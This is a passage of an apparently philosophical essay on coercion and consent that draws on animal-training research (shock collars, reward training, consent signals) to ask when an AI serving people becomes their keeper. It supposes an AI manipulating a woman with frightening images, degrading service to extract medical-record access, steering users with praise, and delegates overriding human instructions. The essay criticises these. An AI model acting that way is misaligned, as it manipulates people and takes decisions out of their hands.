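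Or it could frighten her, perhaps by showing her photographs of advanced tumours and telling her that she may not live to see her new house. Her fear wouldn't necessarily mean that she had been manipulated, since melanoma can kill and she may well be afraid because she has understood this. The AI manipulates her if it picks the pictures for their effect, or leaves out how often such moles are harmless, so that she is more afraid than the facts warrant. She might go to the doctor that afternoon and be very glad she did, but if she found out what the AI had done, she would have reason to discount its next warning.

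Someone who holds the welfare view could accept a good deal of this fright if the likely benefit to her health were large enough. Under the delegate view, the AI makes its case and perhaps raises it again when the move is over. Someone who holds this view has to accept that some people will still not go, and that a few of them will have cancer. Doctors already accept such outcomes when competent patients refuse treatment.

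Giving reasons doesn't remove every danger either, because a very capable AI could win almost any argument by choosing skilfully among true statements. OpenAI rightly counts selective emphasis as steering, so the AI should also give the woman the reasons for waiting. Even then, it may still out-argue her. A person who always loses the argument keeps the right to decide, but over the years her life could come to closely resemble the one the AI would have chosen for her.

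### Ants that give humans instructions

The delegate view described so far assumes that people can give an AI meaningful instructions. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that they could still do so if the AI were as far above people as people are above ants. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what the ants want, by the ants' own concepts, and describes the results in seven fictional memoirs. The difficulty arises even if the humans obey, so it applies to a perfectly loyal delegate.

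In the first memoir, the humans do only the jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They never study disease, and when the ants begin to die in large numbers, the humans go on building bridges. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they set up vast anteater farms and release the animals next to the colonies to have more to kill. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they couldn't have forbidden it because they don't know what a farm is.

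Tighter limits don't help much. In the third memoir, the humans study the world in their spare time and identify a deadly fungus, but they still do only the old jobs for the ants. In the fourth, they may give the ants information but not act. They tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain an infection. In the fifth, they may act on what they know if the ants would recognise the action. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

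In the sixth memoir, the ants have a veto over changes to the things they care about most, such as the ant hill. The humans may do anything else, so they cover Mars with laboratories and prepare to steer the Earth to safety as the sun changes. They do this for the ants, which don't know what a planet is. The ants might have liked to live on other planets too, but that would have meant modifying the ant hill.

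In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has given up asking the ants what they want, and tries to work out what they would want if they understood what humans do. After some controversy, it decides that certain ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, and engineers start building the spaceships. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand the choice would no longer be much like ants. Nussbaum had the same difficulty when she imagined her cat agreeing to be neutered. The council might end up maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain, which would be its own idea of what was good for them. By this stage, the ants' delegates have become their keepers, although no one has disobeyed an instruction.

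### Whether people would be in the ants' position

Conitzer considers several reasons why people might not end up like the ants. One is that the gap in understanding may never become so wide. An AI might understand every subject about as well as a gifted person could understand one after a lifetime of study, and people could then still contribute to decisions with enough effort and help. This assumes that humans can learn everything important, which Conitzer doubts, since people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. The example supports him less than he suggests, because engineers use quantum physics to build lasers, and a customer can say what she wants from a laser without understanding the theory.

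AI might instead far surpass people in some respects, such as speed or engineering, while its general understanding is no deeper than theirs. Instructions would then keep their meaning, as long as its abilities stayed uneven. Conitzer finds this scenario more realistic than the first, at least as a stage that might come before superintelligence, but warns that such an AI could still be dangerous enough to kill everyone.

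A defender of the delegate view could also say that people can authorise a method without understanding it, as surgical patients do. Conitzer's ants can't ask for anything as general as "keep us alive, and check with us before you do anything we might hate". People can, and they could understand a report that their AI was breeding predators in order to kill them. This reply holds only if people can recognise a good result and the AI describes the side effects honestly. It applies to the antifungal and the anteater farms, but not to the spaceships, because no description of them would mean anything to an ant.

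For cases like that, a delegate could leave the option alone, because nobody has authorised it. People would lose whatever benefits they couldn't understand, and this reply assumes that they could bear the loss. Conitzer accepts that some people may settle for this, but wants them to admit what they are giving up. Leaving the option alone would be reasonable for luxuries like near-light-speed travel, but much less attractive if the option were the only way to survive a threat that people also couldn't understand.

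Some philosophers would be more willing to trust the AI's own judgement. If moral realism is true, and there are facts about right and wrong, a superintelligence might be better than people at finding them. But it would also have to act on what it found, and people would have to be willing to accept the answer. Conitzer asks what people would do if it turned out to be right to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. Anyone who would trust the AI's judgement in this way is also no longer defending the delegate view, because they are hoping for a good keeper.

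People might also take longer over the problem, perhaps with help from AI that is advanced but not yet superintelligent. This assumes that they can avoid a race to build something more powerful. It also assumes that the AI would know more than they do about how things look to a superintelligence, and Conitzer thinks it would probably know just as little.

Conitzer's objection succeeds against anyone who expects ordinary instructions to control an AI at any level of ability. It doesn't show that a delegate may make itself a keeper as soon as its principal seems not to understand what she is deciding. A solicitor who thinks his client no longer understands her affairs can't appoint himself her guardian. He has to persuade a court, partly because he would gain power over her if the court believed him. An AI that concluded that people's instructions had stopped making sense would have the same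 conflict of interest, and it would also need to persuade someone else.

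## Whether reward leaves the animal freer than force

A keeper who wants to inject a jaguar can't give it reasons, as an AI can with the person it serves, but she can give it food. After training, the jaguar will press its hip against the mesh and stand still for the needle, so nobody has to net or dart it. Zoos usually call this voluntary, but the keeper also decides when the jaguar eats. If it gets its dinner only by presenting its hip, it may have little choice about the injection.

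### How a keeper trains an animal to accept an injection

The keeper first finds out what this particular jaguar will work for. Brando and Norman (2023) point out in *Handling and Training of Wild Animals* that individual animals like different foods, and that some would rather have play, a toy or the company of other animals.

Next she sets up a marker signal by repeatedly sounding a clicker and immediately giving the jaguar a piece of meat, until it looks for meat whenever it hears the click. She can then click at the exact moment the jaguar does what she wants, even if the meat takes a few seconds to arrive. Without the click, the jaguar might connect the meat with whatever it did next, such as turning away.

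A jaguar is unlikely to offer its hip by chance, so the trainer rewards movements that come closer and closer to what she wants, a technique called shaping. At first, the jaguar earns a click for standing sideways to the mesh. Once it does this reliably, it has to touch the mesh, and later stay there for several seconds. Then she gets it used to contact, first with a finger, then a capped syringe, then a pinch. If it flinches or leaves, she goes back to an easier step. Most practice sessions involve no needle, so the jaguar doesn't learn to expect pain whenever it presents its hip.

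Laboratories use similar steps, but some add pressure. *Behavioral Management as a Coping Strategy for Managing Stressors in Primates* (Palmer, Oppler and Graham, 2022) describes a programme that taught 83 macaques to hold a leg out of their enclosure for medical procedures. Trainers first offered treats by hand. They then brought the monkey close to them by moving a panel inward until it took up 30%, then 50% and finally 90% of the enclosure. When the monkey relaxed and took treats, they moved the panel back, which is negative reinforcement, and added a special reward such as a cupcake. Later they gave the monkeys more space and practised holding a toe, squeezing the foot, pinching the skin and pricking with a needle. If a monkey was anxious, they repeated the step before moving on.

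All 83 macaques completed the training. The typical rhesus macaque took about three hours and the typical cynomolgus macaque just over five. Shy monkeys learned as fast as bold ones, although in earlier research shy monkeys had done worse when trainers used only rewards. Palmer and colleagues had no reward-only group, so they can't show that the panel made the difference. They used it because a monkey could otherwise keep avoiding both the trainer and the treats. The panel therefore took away a shy monkey's option of refusing the offer by staying at the back of its enclosure.

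### What reward training does to stress

In *Testing the Effect of Medical Positive Reinforcement Training on Salivary Cortisol Levels*, Behringer, Stevens and colleagues (2014) studied ten bonobos and seven orangutans at Frankfurt Zoo. In each 20-minute session, a keeper with a clicker and fruit looked into the apes' mouths, trimmed their nails, took their temperatures and checked their hearts and breathing. The apes chewed on cotton rolls before the session, halfway through and at the end, so the researchers could measure the cortisol in their saliva. Cortisol levels did not change significantly in either species.

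The orangutans' median cortisol was 2.92 nanograms per millilitre on ordinary days and 6.59 around upsetting events, such as a move to a new ape house, so the test could detect stress. But both groups had been doing this training for about eight years. The result shows that medical training doesn't stress apes that are used to it, but it doesn't show how they felt when they were learning. The sessions also didn't include injections. Behringer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reward training reduced stress during injections and blood sampling, but these studies measured hormones in blood, and drawing blood can itself raise cortisol.

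Hambrecht, Oerke and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Positive Reinforcement Training and Novel Object Exposure*, measured cortisol in the saliva of ten African elephants at three German zoos before and after ten minutes of routine training rewarded with bread. Fifteen minutes after training began, average cortisol was 23% lower than before the session. When the elephants met an unfamiliar object instead, such as a traffic cone or an air mattress, average cortisol rose by 10% in one year and 20% in the next.

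Hambrecht and colleagues suggest that training may calm elephants, but also that the elephants may have been excited beforehand because they expected bread. Cortisol rises with pleasant excitement as well as fear. A third possibility is that keepers raised the elephants' cortisol by separating them from the group just before the first sample. Levels were about the same before the sessions with unfamiliar objects as before training, which fits this explanation. Sessions in which the elephants only waited would have helped to show which explanation is right.

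These studies give good reason to think that routine reward training causes animals little stress. They can't show that the animals are free to refuse, because an animal with no alternative may still be calm.

### Electronic collars and food rewards

Dog trainers have argued for decades about remote-controlled shock collars. *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars* (China, Mills and Cooper, 2020) compared three groups of 21 dogs, most of which chased sheep or other animals. Trainers nominated by the collar industry taught one group with collars and another without them. Trainers who specialised in rewards taught the third. Each dog had up to 150 minutes of training over five days.

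| Group | Came on first command | Sat on first command |
|---|---|---|
| Industry trainers, with collars | 71.0% | 76.8% |
| Industry trainers, without collars | 72.4% | 72.7% |
| Reward trainers | 82.5% | 83.5% |

Dogs in all three groups rarely ignored a command altogether, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they did so. China and colleagues concluded that collars are unnecessary for teaching dogs to come when called, and that using them causes unnecessary suffering.

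Sargisson and McLean (2021), in a commentary on *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars*, objected that the trial didn't test the problem that had brought the dogs there. The dogs were mostly on a lead and spent about 70% of the time within a metre of the trainer, where few dogs would attack a sheep. The reward group also had different trainers, at a different place and time of year, and nobody had measured the dogs' obedience beforehand. In *Response*, Cooper, Mills and China (2021) defended their statistics and noted that they had been careful not to recommend any particular law.

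The objection about trainers is a good one. The reward group may have done better because it was taught better. But the objection doesn't affect the comparison between the first two groups, which had the same trainers. Those trainers got almost the same results without the collars, so the shocks seem to have added nothing to ordinary obedience near a handler.

Johnson and Wynne (2024), in *Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods*, let dogs chase a plastic lure that a motor pulled quickly round a field. Six dogs heard the trainer say "banana" and then got a shock as they reached the lure. Eleven others learned in one session that "banana" meant a treat, and could then earn treats by coming back when they heard it. For six of these eleven, the lure stood still at first.

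The dogs with collars stopped chasing within two sessions and did not chase in the first three tests. In the fourth test, which used a new field and a new lure, four of the six passed according to the results section, but the abstract gives 67% as the share that chased. Every dog in the food groups failed every test. All the dogs with collars yelped when shocked, but Johnson and Wynne saw few other signs of stress. The dogs moved too fast for them to observe subtle signs such as ear position, and only nine dogs across all the groups gave complete cortisol samples.

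In *What evidence can validate a dog training method?*, Bastos, Warren and Krupenye (2024) question both the training and the conclusion that the shocks did little harm. They point out that the food-trained dogs never learned anything to do instead of chasing. Johnson and Wynne themselves accept that slower training with food might have worked. Both trainers also used electronic collars in their ordinary work, so they may have been better at that method.

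The trial shows a difference between reward and force. Dogs love to chase, and the food-trained dogs declined a treat 23 metres away because it wasn't worth giving up the chase. The other dogs could not avoid the shock by declining it, because it made the chase itself painful. In Pettit's terms, the trainer interfered with their choice by attaching a penalty to one of the options. The penalty made the collar more effective here, which might justify using one on a dog that would otherwise run under a car. But it also left these dogs less free than the food-trained ones, so an owner who wants a guaranteed result has a reason to prefer the method that gives the dog less freedom.

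Better trials would help. In *COMPASS Guidelines for Conducting Welfare-Focused Research into Behaviour Modification of Animals*, McGreevy, Mellor and colleagues (2026) list 124 recommendations. They include using groups with similar training histories, several trainers, long-term follow-up, and staff who don't know what result to expect. The last is hard to arrange when a trainer is holding the remote control. They also warn that if a poor measure of stress doesn't change, researchers can't conclude that the animal was fine. The guidelines draw on their own experience as researchers and reviewers, not on a formal survey of experts, but most of the points are hard to dispute.

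Researchers should report any deprivation of food or water. Otherwise, they could describe a method as reward-based without mentioning that the animals were hungry.

### How a reward can coerce

The political theorists Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, who wrote the animal rights book *Zoopolis*, regard reward training as essentially coercive. Fenton offers three considerations that support their view in the case of laboratories. Trainers pick the rewards that animals find hardest to resist, which looks manipulative, especially if the attraction is innate. Staff often have restraint or unpleasant stimuli ready to use if the reward fails. The animal also can't opt out, since staff will use it in the experiment whether it cooperates or not.

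The point about attraction seems weak. A host who cooks a guest's favourite meal also chooses something hard to resist, but she isn't coercing anyone. The lack of any way out is much more serious. If staff will hold a monkey down when it refuses a biscuit, the biscuit only gives it a choice between a pleasant injection and an unpleasant one. That choice matters to the monkey, but it has no say in whether the injection happens. Fenton's rule on sustained dissent would let the monkey refuse the injection.

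Even without restraint in reserve, a reward can leave an animal little choice. The psychologist Israel Goldiamond, who worked with human patients, held that a person has a genuine choice only if there is more than one way to get an outcome that matters to them. Heidenreich and Pedersen (2025), in *The Constructional Approach to Zoo Animal Training*, apply his idea to zoo animals. If n is the number of ways an animal can get the outcome, its degrees of freedom are

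F = n − 1

If a jaguar can get meat only by presenting its hip, it has one route to the meat, so F = 1 − 1 = 0. By this measure the keeper is coercing the jaguar, although she uses only rewards. If she puts a second bowl of the same meat where the jaguar can reach it whatever it does, it has two routes, so F = 2 − 1 = 1. If the jaguar still comes to the mesh, hunger can't be the reason.

The second bowl raises F above zero only if the jaguar can use it. The bowl has to be within reach during the training, the meat has to be as good, and the jaguar has to know how to get it.

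At Fota Wildlife Park in Ireland, keepers wanted a rhinoceros to lean against a barrier for examinations, but she kept leaving to visit her calf or offering behaviours she had learned earlier, such as opening her mouth. The keepers began to reward those too, along with small movements towards leaning. According to Heidenreich and Pedersen, she then leaned more often and stopped leaving. This was one rhinoceros, and she still had to do something for the food. Her case doesn't show whether an animal with free food would cooperate, but it suggests that extra ways to earn a reward need not ruin the training.

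The formula counts the routes to one outcome, so the answer depends on which outcome the keeper picks. At the Audubon Zoo in New Orleans, keepers taught a jaguar a cue that meant it could choose which part of its body to present for an injection. If it can choose either hip, it has one degree of freedom about where the needle goes, but none about whether to have the injection. Keepers at the Santa Barbara Zoo discussed going further with an Amur leopard that had started ringing a bell during training. They would reward it for ringing the bell when it didn't want to do what they had asked, which would let it refuse and still be fed.

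The formula also doesn't measure how much the animal needs the reward. A jaguar that has eaten a full dinner might get an extra piece of liver only by presenting its hip, but it can easily do without the liver. Heidenreich and Pedersen partly allow for this by counting only outcomes that the animal especially values at the time. Someone still has to judge which outcomes those are, and a trainer will be tempted to leave out the ones that would make her look coercive.

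The formula also leaves out who controls the routes. The same keeper fills both bowls, and she can take one away tomorrow. A republican theorist would say that the second bowl improves the jaguar's day but leaves the animal as dependent on her as before.

### The dispute over ranking methods

Many trainers rank methods by how unpleasant or intrusive they are and start with the mildest. In Steven Lindsay's version, called LIMA for "least intrusive, minimally aversive", a trainer first tries methods that use nothing unpleasant and moves on to harsher ones only if those fail. Anyone who wants to use force must justify it, and an impatient owner has a reason not to start with a shock collar.

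Heidenreich and Pedersen think that such rankings lead trainers to choose a method before they understand the behaviour. In their example, a bird is afraid of its keeper. A trainer who starts with the gentlest-sounding method might feed it for sitting on a perch while the keeper stands nearby. The bird stays for the food, but it is still afraid, and when the food stops it tries to get away again. Heidenreich and Pedersen also cite research on human patients, where rigidly working up a ranking delayed effective treatment and exposed them to more unpleasant procedures.

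Rabbits at the Copenhagen Zoo ran from the device that reads their microchips because they wanted distance from it. A keeper held it far enough away for them to stay calm, took it away as soon as they did, and gradually brought it closer. The rabbits could get rid of the device either by running or by staying calm, which gave them one degree of freedom. She used food only after they eventually came up to the device. A simple ranking would put food ahead of negative reinforcement, although the rabbits wanted distance most.

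Sargisson and McLean criticise gentle-first training on different grounds. They think that when the life of a dog or another animal is at stake, one or two strong shocks may be better than many weak ones that don't work. They cite the way New Zealand trains hunting dogs to avoid kiwi, by giving each dog a strong shock near a stuffed bird. Most dogs then keep away from kiwi for a long time, some for up to three years.

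Defenders of ranking can reply that its critics ask a lot of trainers, who need time and skill to find out what maintains a behaviour. Johnson and Wynne report that American dog trainers don't need a licence, and that more than half of a sample of highly rated ones documented no relevant education. They therefore doubt that LIMA works in practice, because a poor trainer may give up on a gentle method that she used badly. But she would probably be even worse at working out why a dog barks, and a rule against starting with shocks would at least limit the damage. The evidence for Heidenreich and Pedersen's approach is also thin. Much of it comes from student theses and case reports by practitioners, including material from the training company Heidenreich works for.

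Eduardo Fernandez has proposed a compromise called LIFE, for "least inhibitive, functionally effective". Under it, trainers should give animals a range of choices and check that a new behaviour meets the need behind the old one. This seems better than ranking methods by name. A more useful ranking would go by what the animal loses if it refuses. A keeper who withholds a jaguar's dinner until it presents its hip is using positive reinforcement, and would rank near the gentle end of most existing rankings. The keeper with the rabbits would rank as harsher, although her rabbits could always run away.

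### Warnings before something unpleasant

Handlers can also make things easier for animals by letting them know what is about to happen. Brando and Norman describe a study of capuchin monkeys whose keepers began to knock before entering the enclosure. The monkeys learned what the knock meant and showed significantly less anxious behaviour. Knocking takes almost no effort, and it also helps the monkeys between visits, because they have no reason to expect anyone until they hear a knock.

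The knock lets the monkeys predict the keeper's arrival but not control it. Some warnings let animals do both. In a 1950s laboratory experiment, a light went out shortly before a dog received a severe shock through the floor of its box. At first the dogs jumped over a barrier only after the shock had started. Later they jumped when the light went out and avoided the shock.

Virtual fences for cattle work on the same principle, without posts or wire. Each animal wears a collar that tracks its position, plays a tone as it nears the boundary and gives it a shock if it keeps going. A cow that has learned that the shock follows the tone turns back when it hears the tone, so it may rarely get a shock after the first few days.

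The stress such a system causes probably depends on how consistent it is. Johnson and Wynne describe an experiment by Schalke and colleagues in which laboratory beagles got strong shocks under three conditions. Cortisol rose least in beagles shocked when they went for a dummy prey animal, more in those shocked for disobeying a command to come, and most in those shocked at random. Unlike the first group, the last couldn't work out what to avoid. A virtual fence with a faulty collar, or one whose boundary moved every day without a clear tone, would put cattle closer to that position.

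Shock collars for dogs can also give a warning before the shock, usually a vibration. *The Welfare Consequences and Efficacy of Training Pet Dogs* (Cooper, Cracknell and colleagues, 2014) describes a preliminary study of nine dogs whose behaviour worsened and whose cortisol rose after shocks. China and colleagues note that some of the trainers in that study had used the highest settings and given no warning. McGreevy and colleagues now ask researchers to give a warning before anything aversive.

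A warning makes a penalty less frightening, but it doesn't make it fair. A cow that turns back at the tone avoids a shock that only the farmer's collar would have given it. The cow may graze calmly for months because it has learned exactly where it may not go. On the welfare view this could be almost ideal, particularly if the fence keeps the cow off a road. On the republican view, the farmer has as much power over the cow as before, and can now move the boundary without moving any posts.

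### When an incentive is fair to the weaker party

An incentive is fairest when the weaker party can refuse it and be no worse off. A jaguar can ignore extra liver if it has had a full dinner, but not if it is still waiting to be fed. The stronger party also shouldn't use a net or panel after a refusal. If the weaker party badly needs the reward, it should have another way to get it, preferably one the stronger party doesn't control.

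These conditions also apply to people. Suppose an AI offers a woman a month's free service if she lets it read her medical records. If she can say no and carry on as before, this is an ordinary offer. If the AI has first slowed her existing service, so that she needs the free month to get back what she had, the offer is closer to withholding food. Unlike a jaguar, she can also ask why the AI or its owner wants the records, and a fair offer would include an honest answer.

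Convenience is harder to judge because nobody has to withhold anything. An AI that renews a patient's prescriptions removes a chore, so it works by negative reinforcement, like a car that stops beeping when the driver buckles up. At first she could also phone the pharmacy or walk there, which gives her three routes and two degrees of freedom. If everyone uses an AI, the pharmacy may stop answering the phone and then close its counter. She would then have one route and no degrees of freedom, although every step had made her life easier and nobody had threatened her. Whoever ran the AI could then attach conditions to her medicine.

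The old routes only have to be good enough that she could go back to them without serious loss. Requiring them to be equally good, as the rule for the jaguar's second bowl does, would be too strict, because anyone who offered people something better than they already had would then be coercing them. It would help if she had records that someone else could use, as with the woman whose AI managed her savings.

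Shaping raises a separate problem, because a person may agree in small steps to something she would have refused if asked for all of it at the start. An AI might ask to see her calendar, then her email, then her bank account, and save her a little more time at each step. A keeper training a jaguar works in small steps because she can't explain to it where they lead, but an AI can explain. It should therefore say at the beginning what it expects to ask for later, and let the person stop at any step without losing what she already has.

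People can also choose to be trained. A man might ask his AI to hold back the next episode of a series until he has practised the piano. Practising is then his only way to get the episode, but he can cancel the arrangement, as could the man who wanted shopping offers kept out of his sight. If the AI instead praised him warmly whenever he took its advice and was a little cooler whenever he didn't, he would probably take its advice more often, whether or not the advice was good, and he might never notice why.

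## Whether a handler can tell agreement from submission

A dog stands still on the examination table while a vet feels its belly. It may be calm, it may be frozen with fear, or it may have given up because struggling changed nothing on earlier visits. The vet can finish her examination in any of these cases, so she has little practical reason to find out why the dog is still. But anyone who cares about the dog's fear, or thinks its refusal should count, needs to know.

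### Signs of fear in an animal that keeps still

Johnson points out that prey species may freeze under stress, while a predator may become more aggressive. A handler who relies on struggling as the sign of distress will therefore misjudge a rabbit more often than a tiger. Johnson also warns that overriding animals' refusals could lead to learned helplessness, in which an animal stops trying to change its situation because its efforts have had no effect. So a handler who ignores refusals may see fewer of them over time and conclude that her animals have come to like her.

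People who work with dogs look for signs of stress such as panting, lip licking and yawning, and researchers measure heart rate and cortisol. Horowitz (2021), in *Considering the “Dog” in Dog–Human Interaction*, notes that studies of therapy dogs using these signs have had mixed results, perhaps because the studies used different measures and the dogs differed so much. Each sign also has harmless causes. Dogs pant when they are hot and yawn when they are tired, and the zoo elephants may have had high cortisol before training because they were looking forward to bread.

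No measurement can settle whether an animal is agreeing or submitting, because observers can only "cautiously infer" what it experiences (Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb, 2023, *The agency domain and behavioral interactions*). Several signs together are better evidence than one, especially if the handler knows how the animal behaves when nobody is handling it. Training also helps. Horowitz cites research in which people often misread dogs but readily learned to read them better.

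How an animal stops resisting may reveal more than the fact that it has stopped. In *Escape Variables and Avoidance Conditioning*, Bagne (1967) studied animals that had learned to avoid something unpleasant and later stopped avoiding it. Some stopped because they had relaxed, and others because they froze. The ones that relaxed became slower and more erratic before they stopped. Bagne concluded that researchers who only count the trials until an animal stops treat two different processes as one. A vet who notes only that a dog no longer struggles similarly fails to distinguish a relaxed dog from a frozen one.

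Many handlers take eating as a sign of ease, since frightened animals often refuse food. *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* (Heidenreich and Pedersen, 2026) describes a tiger at Copenhagen Zoo that ate without being at ease. It behaved aggressively towards one caregiver, and when keepers offered it food, it ate while staring at that person. Each time it settled down to eat, the person came closer, so staying calm brought the tiger what it was trying to avoid. Another research group saw a similar conflict in three tigers, whose aggression ended only when the trainers rewarded them by moving away. A dog that licks cheese from a mat during an examination may be comfortable, or it may just want the cheese enough to put up with the vet.

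### Signals that the animal controls

Some trainers try to avoid these ambiguities by teaching the animal a signal to start or stop a procedure. In the chin rest, the vet begins when the dog puts its chin on a hand or cushion and stops if the dog lifts it. In the "bucket game", the dog looks at a bucket of treats when it is ready and looks away when it wants a break. Trainers call a behaviour that begins a procedure a "start button" and one that ends it a "stop button".

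*A Review on Mitigating Fear and Aggression in Dogs and Cats* advises vets not to use a stop signal when the animal will probably want to stop and they can't let it. Instead, they should use rewards to get the animal used to restraint. This is sensible, because a dog that lifts its chin from the cushion and finds the vet still holding its ear learns that the signal doesn't work. After that, the vet could tell very little about whether the dog agrees from seeing its chin on the cushion.

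Even an honest chin rest is hard to interpret, because trainers teach it with food. *Training pet dogs for eye-tracking and awake fMRI* describes a laboratory procedure in which the dog first explores the room and equipment freely. Trainers then use a clicker and treats, as the jaguar's keeper did, until the dog lays its head on the chin rest at a hand signal or the word "Rest". A dog that does this may be willing to take part, or it may be obeying a command for a treat, as it would when told to sit. Lifting its chin is better evidence of what it wants, because the dog gives up a treat to do it.

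Handlers can also keep an animal's cooperation by making it hard to foresee what will happen. Erickson (2013) reports in *Oral Syringe Training Animals* that animals commonly stop performing a trained behaviour once the real procedure proves unpleasant. Erickson tested on three rats whether keeping the surroundings the same in pleasant and unpleasant sessions would prevent this. Practice sessions without a needle also make an injection harder to foresee. When a jaguar presses its hip to the mesh, it is agreeing to a session that usually involves no injection.

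Zoo trainers have tried more unusual signals, such as the Amur leopard's bell. Keepers had rewarded the leopard for ringing it before, and they later discussed whether the ringing meant that the leopard didn't know what they wanted or that it would rather do something else. The leopard may also have rung the bell because it remembered getting food for it. When the jaguar chooses an injection site, keepers can learn only where it would rather have the needle.

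The evidence for these signals is mostly practitioners' experience. The reports of the bell and the choice of injection site each describe one animal, and Heidenreich and Pedersen acknowledge that their published cases are successes and that failures may have gone unreported. Many more people use the chin rest and the bucket game, but that doesn't show that the signals track what animals want. Novack, Schnell-Peskin and colleagues (2023), in *The Science and Social Validity of Companion Animal Welfare*, call much of the research on changing animals' behaviour "evidence-inspired rather than evidence-based". They want trainers to build real choices into their methods and to measure the animal's welfare before, during and after training.

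A refusal can be ambiguous too. A trainer interviewed in Fenzi Dog Sports Academy's *The Role of Choice and Habit in Dog Training* says a dog that walks away from training may be bored, anxious, puzzled or tired, and she advises letting it leave in every case. A handler can easily follow this advice without knowing why the dog left, but would need to know why it stayed before treating that as agreement.

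The "canine consent test" in *Recognizing and Mitigating Canine Stress during Animal Assisted Interventions* treats stillness as a refusal. A person stands sideways to the dog and holds out an open palm near its chest. If the dog comes forward and touches the hand, the person may stroke it. If it moves away or stays where it is, the person leaves it alone. Some dogs that wouldn't have minded being stroked will miss out, but that seems a small loss if it keeps people from touching frightened dogs.

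### Horses that ask for a blanket

The best-tested signal of this kind comes from horses. In *Horses can learn to use symbols to communicate their preferences*, Mejdell, Buvik and colleagues (2016) taught 23 horses to touch one of three white boards with their muzzles. A horizontal bar meant "put a blanket on", a vertical bar "take it off", and a blank board "no change". The ten-step training took 10 to 15 minutes a day. Most of the horses could use the boards by about day 11, according to Popular Science's *Horses Can Learn To Communicate Specific Needs To People*, and all 23 could by day 14.

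The researchers also made the horses hot or cold to help them learn and to check that they understood. According to UConn Extension's *Equine Management*, the horses asked for blankets when it was wet, windy and cold, and did without them in nice weather. Warmblood horses learned slightly faster than cold-blooded breeds, probably because they had already been trained with rewards.

In HowStuffWorks' *Horses Can Be Taught to Communicate With Us Using Symbols*, Mejdell explains that the trainers rewarded every choice, including "no change". Food therefore can't explain why a horse touched one board on a cold day and another on a warm one. The researchers could also check the horses' answers against the weather. A young horse called Blue always asked for a change and seemed, in Potter's description, to enjoy putting the humans to work. Without the weather as a check, the researchers might have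 taken every touch of his muzzle as a wish to be warmer or cooler. He needed extra sessions in the heat and cold to learn that his choices affected his own comfort.

Janne Winther Christensen, who studies horse behaviour at Aarhus University, told Science Norway that she wasn't surprised the horses could do this, because horses readily learn to connect signals with consequences. If so, what horses can tell people may be limited mainly by what people ask them. For example, none of the boards meant "stop" or "leave me alone".

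### Rats that were working to leave

A handler may also be wrong about what the animal is working for. Hannah McGee tested this with rats in her 2025 master's thesis, *Choice Is Not Enough*, which Heidenreich and Pedersen describe. The rats performed a trained task and got food, and they looked like willing participants. McGee then let them get food either by doing the task or by eating food that was freely available. She also gave them two ways to get out of the training: they could go into a tunnel or step off the platform.

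The rats consistently got out. Heidenreich and Pedersen conclude that the rats had kept performing mainly for the chance to get away from the training, not for the food. This could happen if, for example, finishing the task ended the session. The rats would then have worked quickly and without fuss, and a trainer might have mistaken their speed for enthusiasm.

A rat that has eaten its fill of free food has less reason to stay on a platform, so its leaving doesn't prove that it had wanted to leave all along. Comparing it with equally well-fed rats that had never been trained there would help to rule out fullness as the explanation. Either way, the rats' earlier performance was poor evidence of willingness, since it would have looked the same whether or not they liked the training.

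The experiment also shows why a second bowl of meat isn't enough to establish that a jaguar comes to the mesh willingly. Even if the jaguar isn't hungry, it may present its hip because it has learned that the keeper then goes away. To find out, the keeper would have to give the jaguar another way to make her leave.

### Dogs that could walk out of a brain scanner

The pet dogs in the Emory University scanning studies were free to leave, so their staying is better evidence of agreement than a dog's stillness on an examination table. The researchers counted a dog as assenting if it didn't show "any signs of not wanting to participate".

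Johnson objects that this is closer to acquiescence, which needs no foresight. That seems right about the definition, since a dog that had frozen might also show no sign that the researchers recognised. The objection is less convincing for dogs that have practised for the scan. Such a dog doesn't know what a brain scan is for, but it can learn from repeated sessions that it will lie still somewhere noisy and get treats. If it goes in again without anyone pushing it, it has a fair idea of what to expect. It can also leave without losing much if it misses only the treats and still goes home with its owner to its usual dinner.

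### When agreement is informative

In all these cases, an animal's agreement is good evidence of willingness only if the animal could have refused, knew it could, and would have lost little by refusing.

The reasoning can be put as a ratio. Let L be how much likelier a willing animal is to stay than an unwilling one:

L = P(stays | willing) / P(stays | unwilling)

Suppose a willing dog stays on its mat 90% of the time, and an unwilling dog that can leave without losing anything stays 10% of the time. Then L = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and a vet who started out 50% confident that the dog was willing can be 90% confident after seeing it stay. If an unwilling dog would lose its dinner by leaving, it might stay 75% of the time. Then L = 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2, and her confidence should rise only to about 55%. If the door is shut, every dog stays, so L = 1 and she learns nothing. These percentages are invented,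 but whatever the real ones are, the vet learns less from seeing a dog stay when unwilling dogs are more likely to stay too.

The distinction between a shut door and a lost dinner also appears in medical ethics. *Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention* follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in separating compulsion, which makes an alternative impossible, from coercion, which makes its consequences too bad for it to be attractive. The philosopher Tom Dougherty adds that coerced people are often unsure or misled about what will happen if they refuse. An animal that has never tried the open door may be similarly unsure or misled about what will happen if it leaves, and will behave as though the door were shut. A handler can teach it that it can leave by letting it do so several times before she needs it to stay.

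### People who click "accept"

Scanlon, in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, imagines someone rushing to meet a deadline when a box on the screen demands a software update. The box keeps coming back, so the person clicks "Install", then clicks "Agree" on a screen of small print without reading it, and only later wonders what the terms were. The person agreed to get rid of the box, though the click looks like a decision about the terms. McGee's rats were also mainly trying to get away from one thing when they seemed to be working for another.

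A company could test whether people really accepted its terms by running a version of her experiment. It could let them close the dialog box for good without agreeing, keep the software working, and count how many still clicked "Agree". Few companies have much reason to do this. Pozen and Levinson (2026) describe a crisis of consent that extends from private agreements to constitutional democracy and global governance, and they question whether the available legal repairs adequately protect vulnerable parties.

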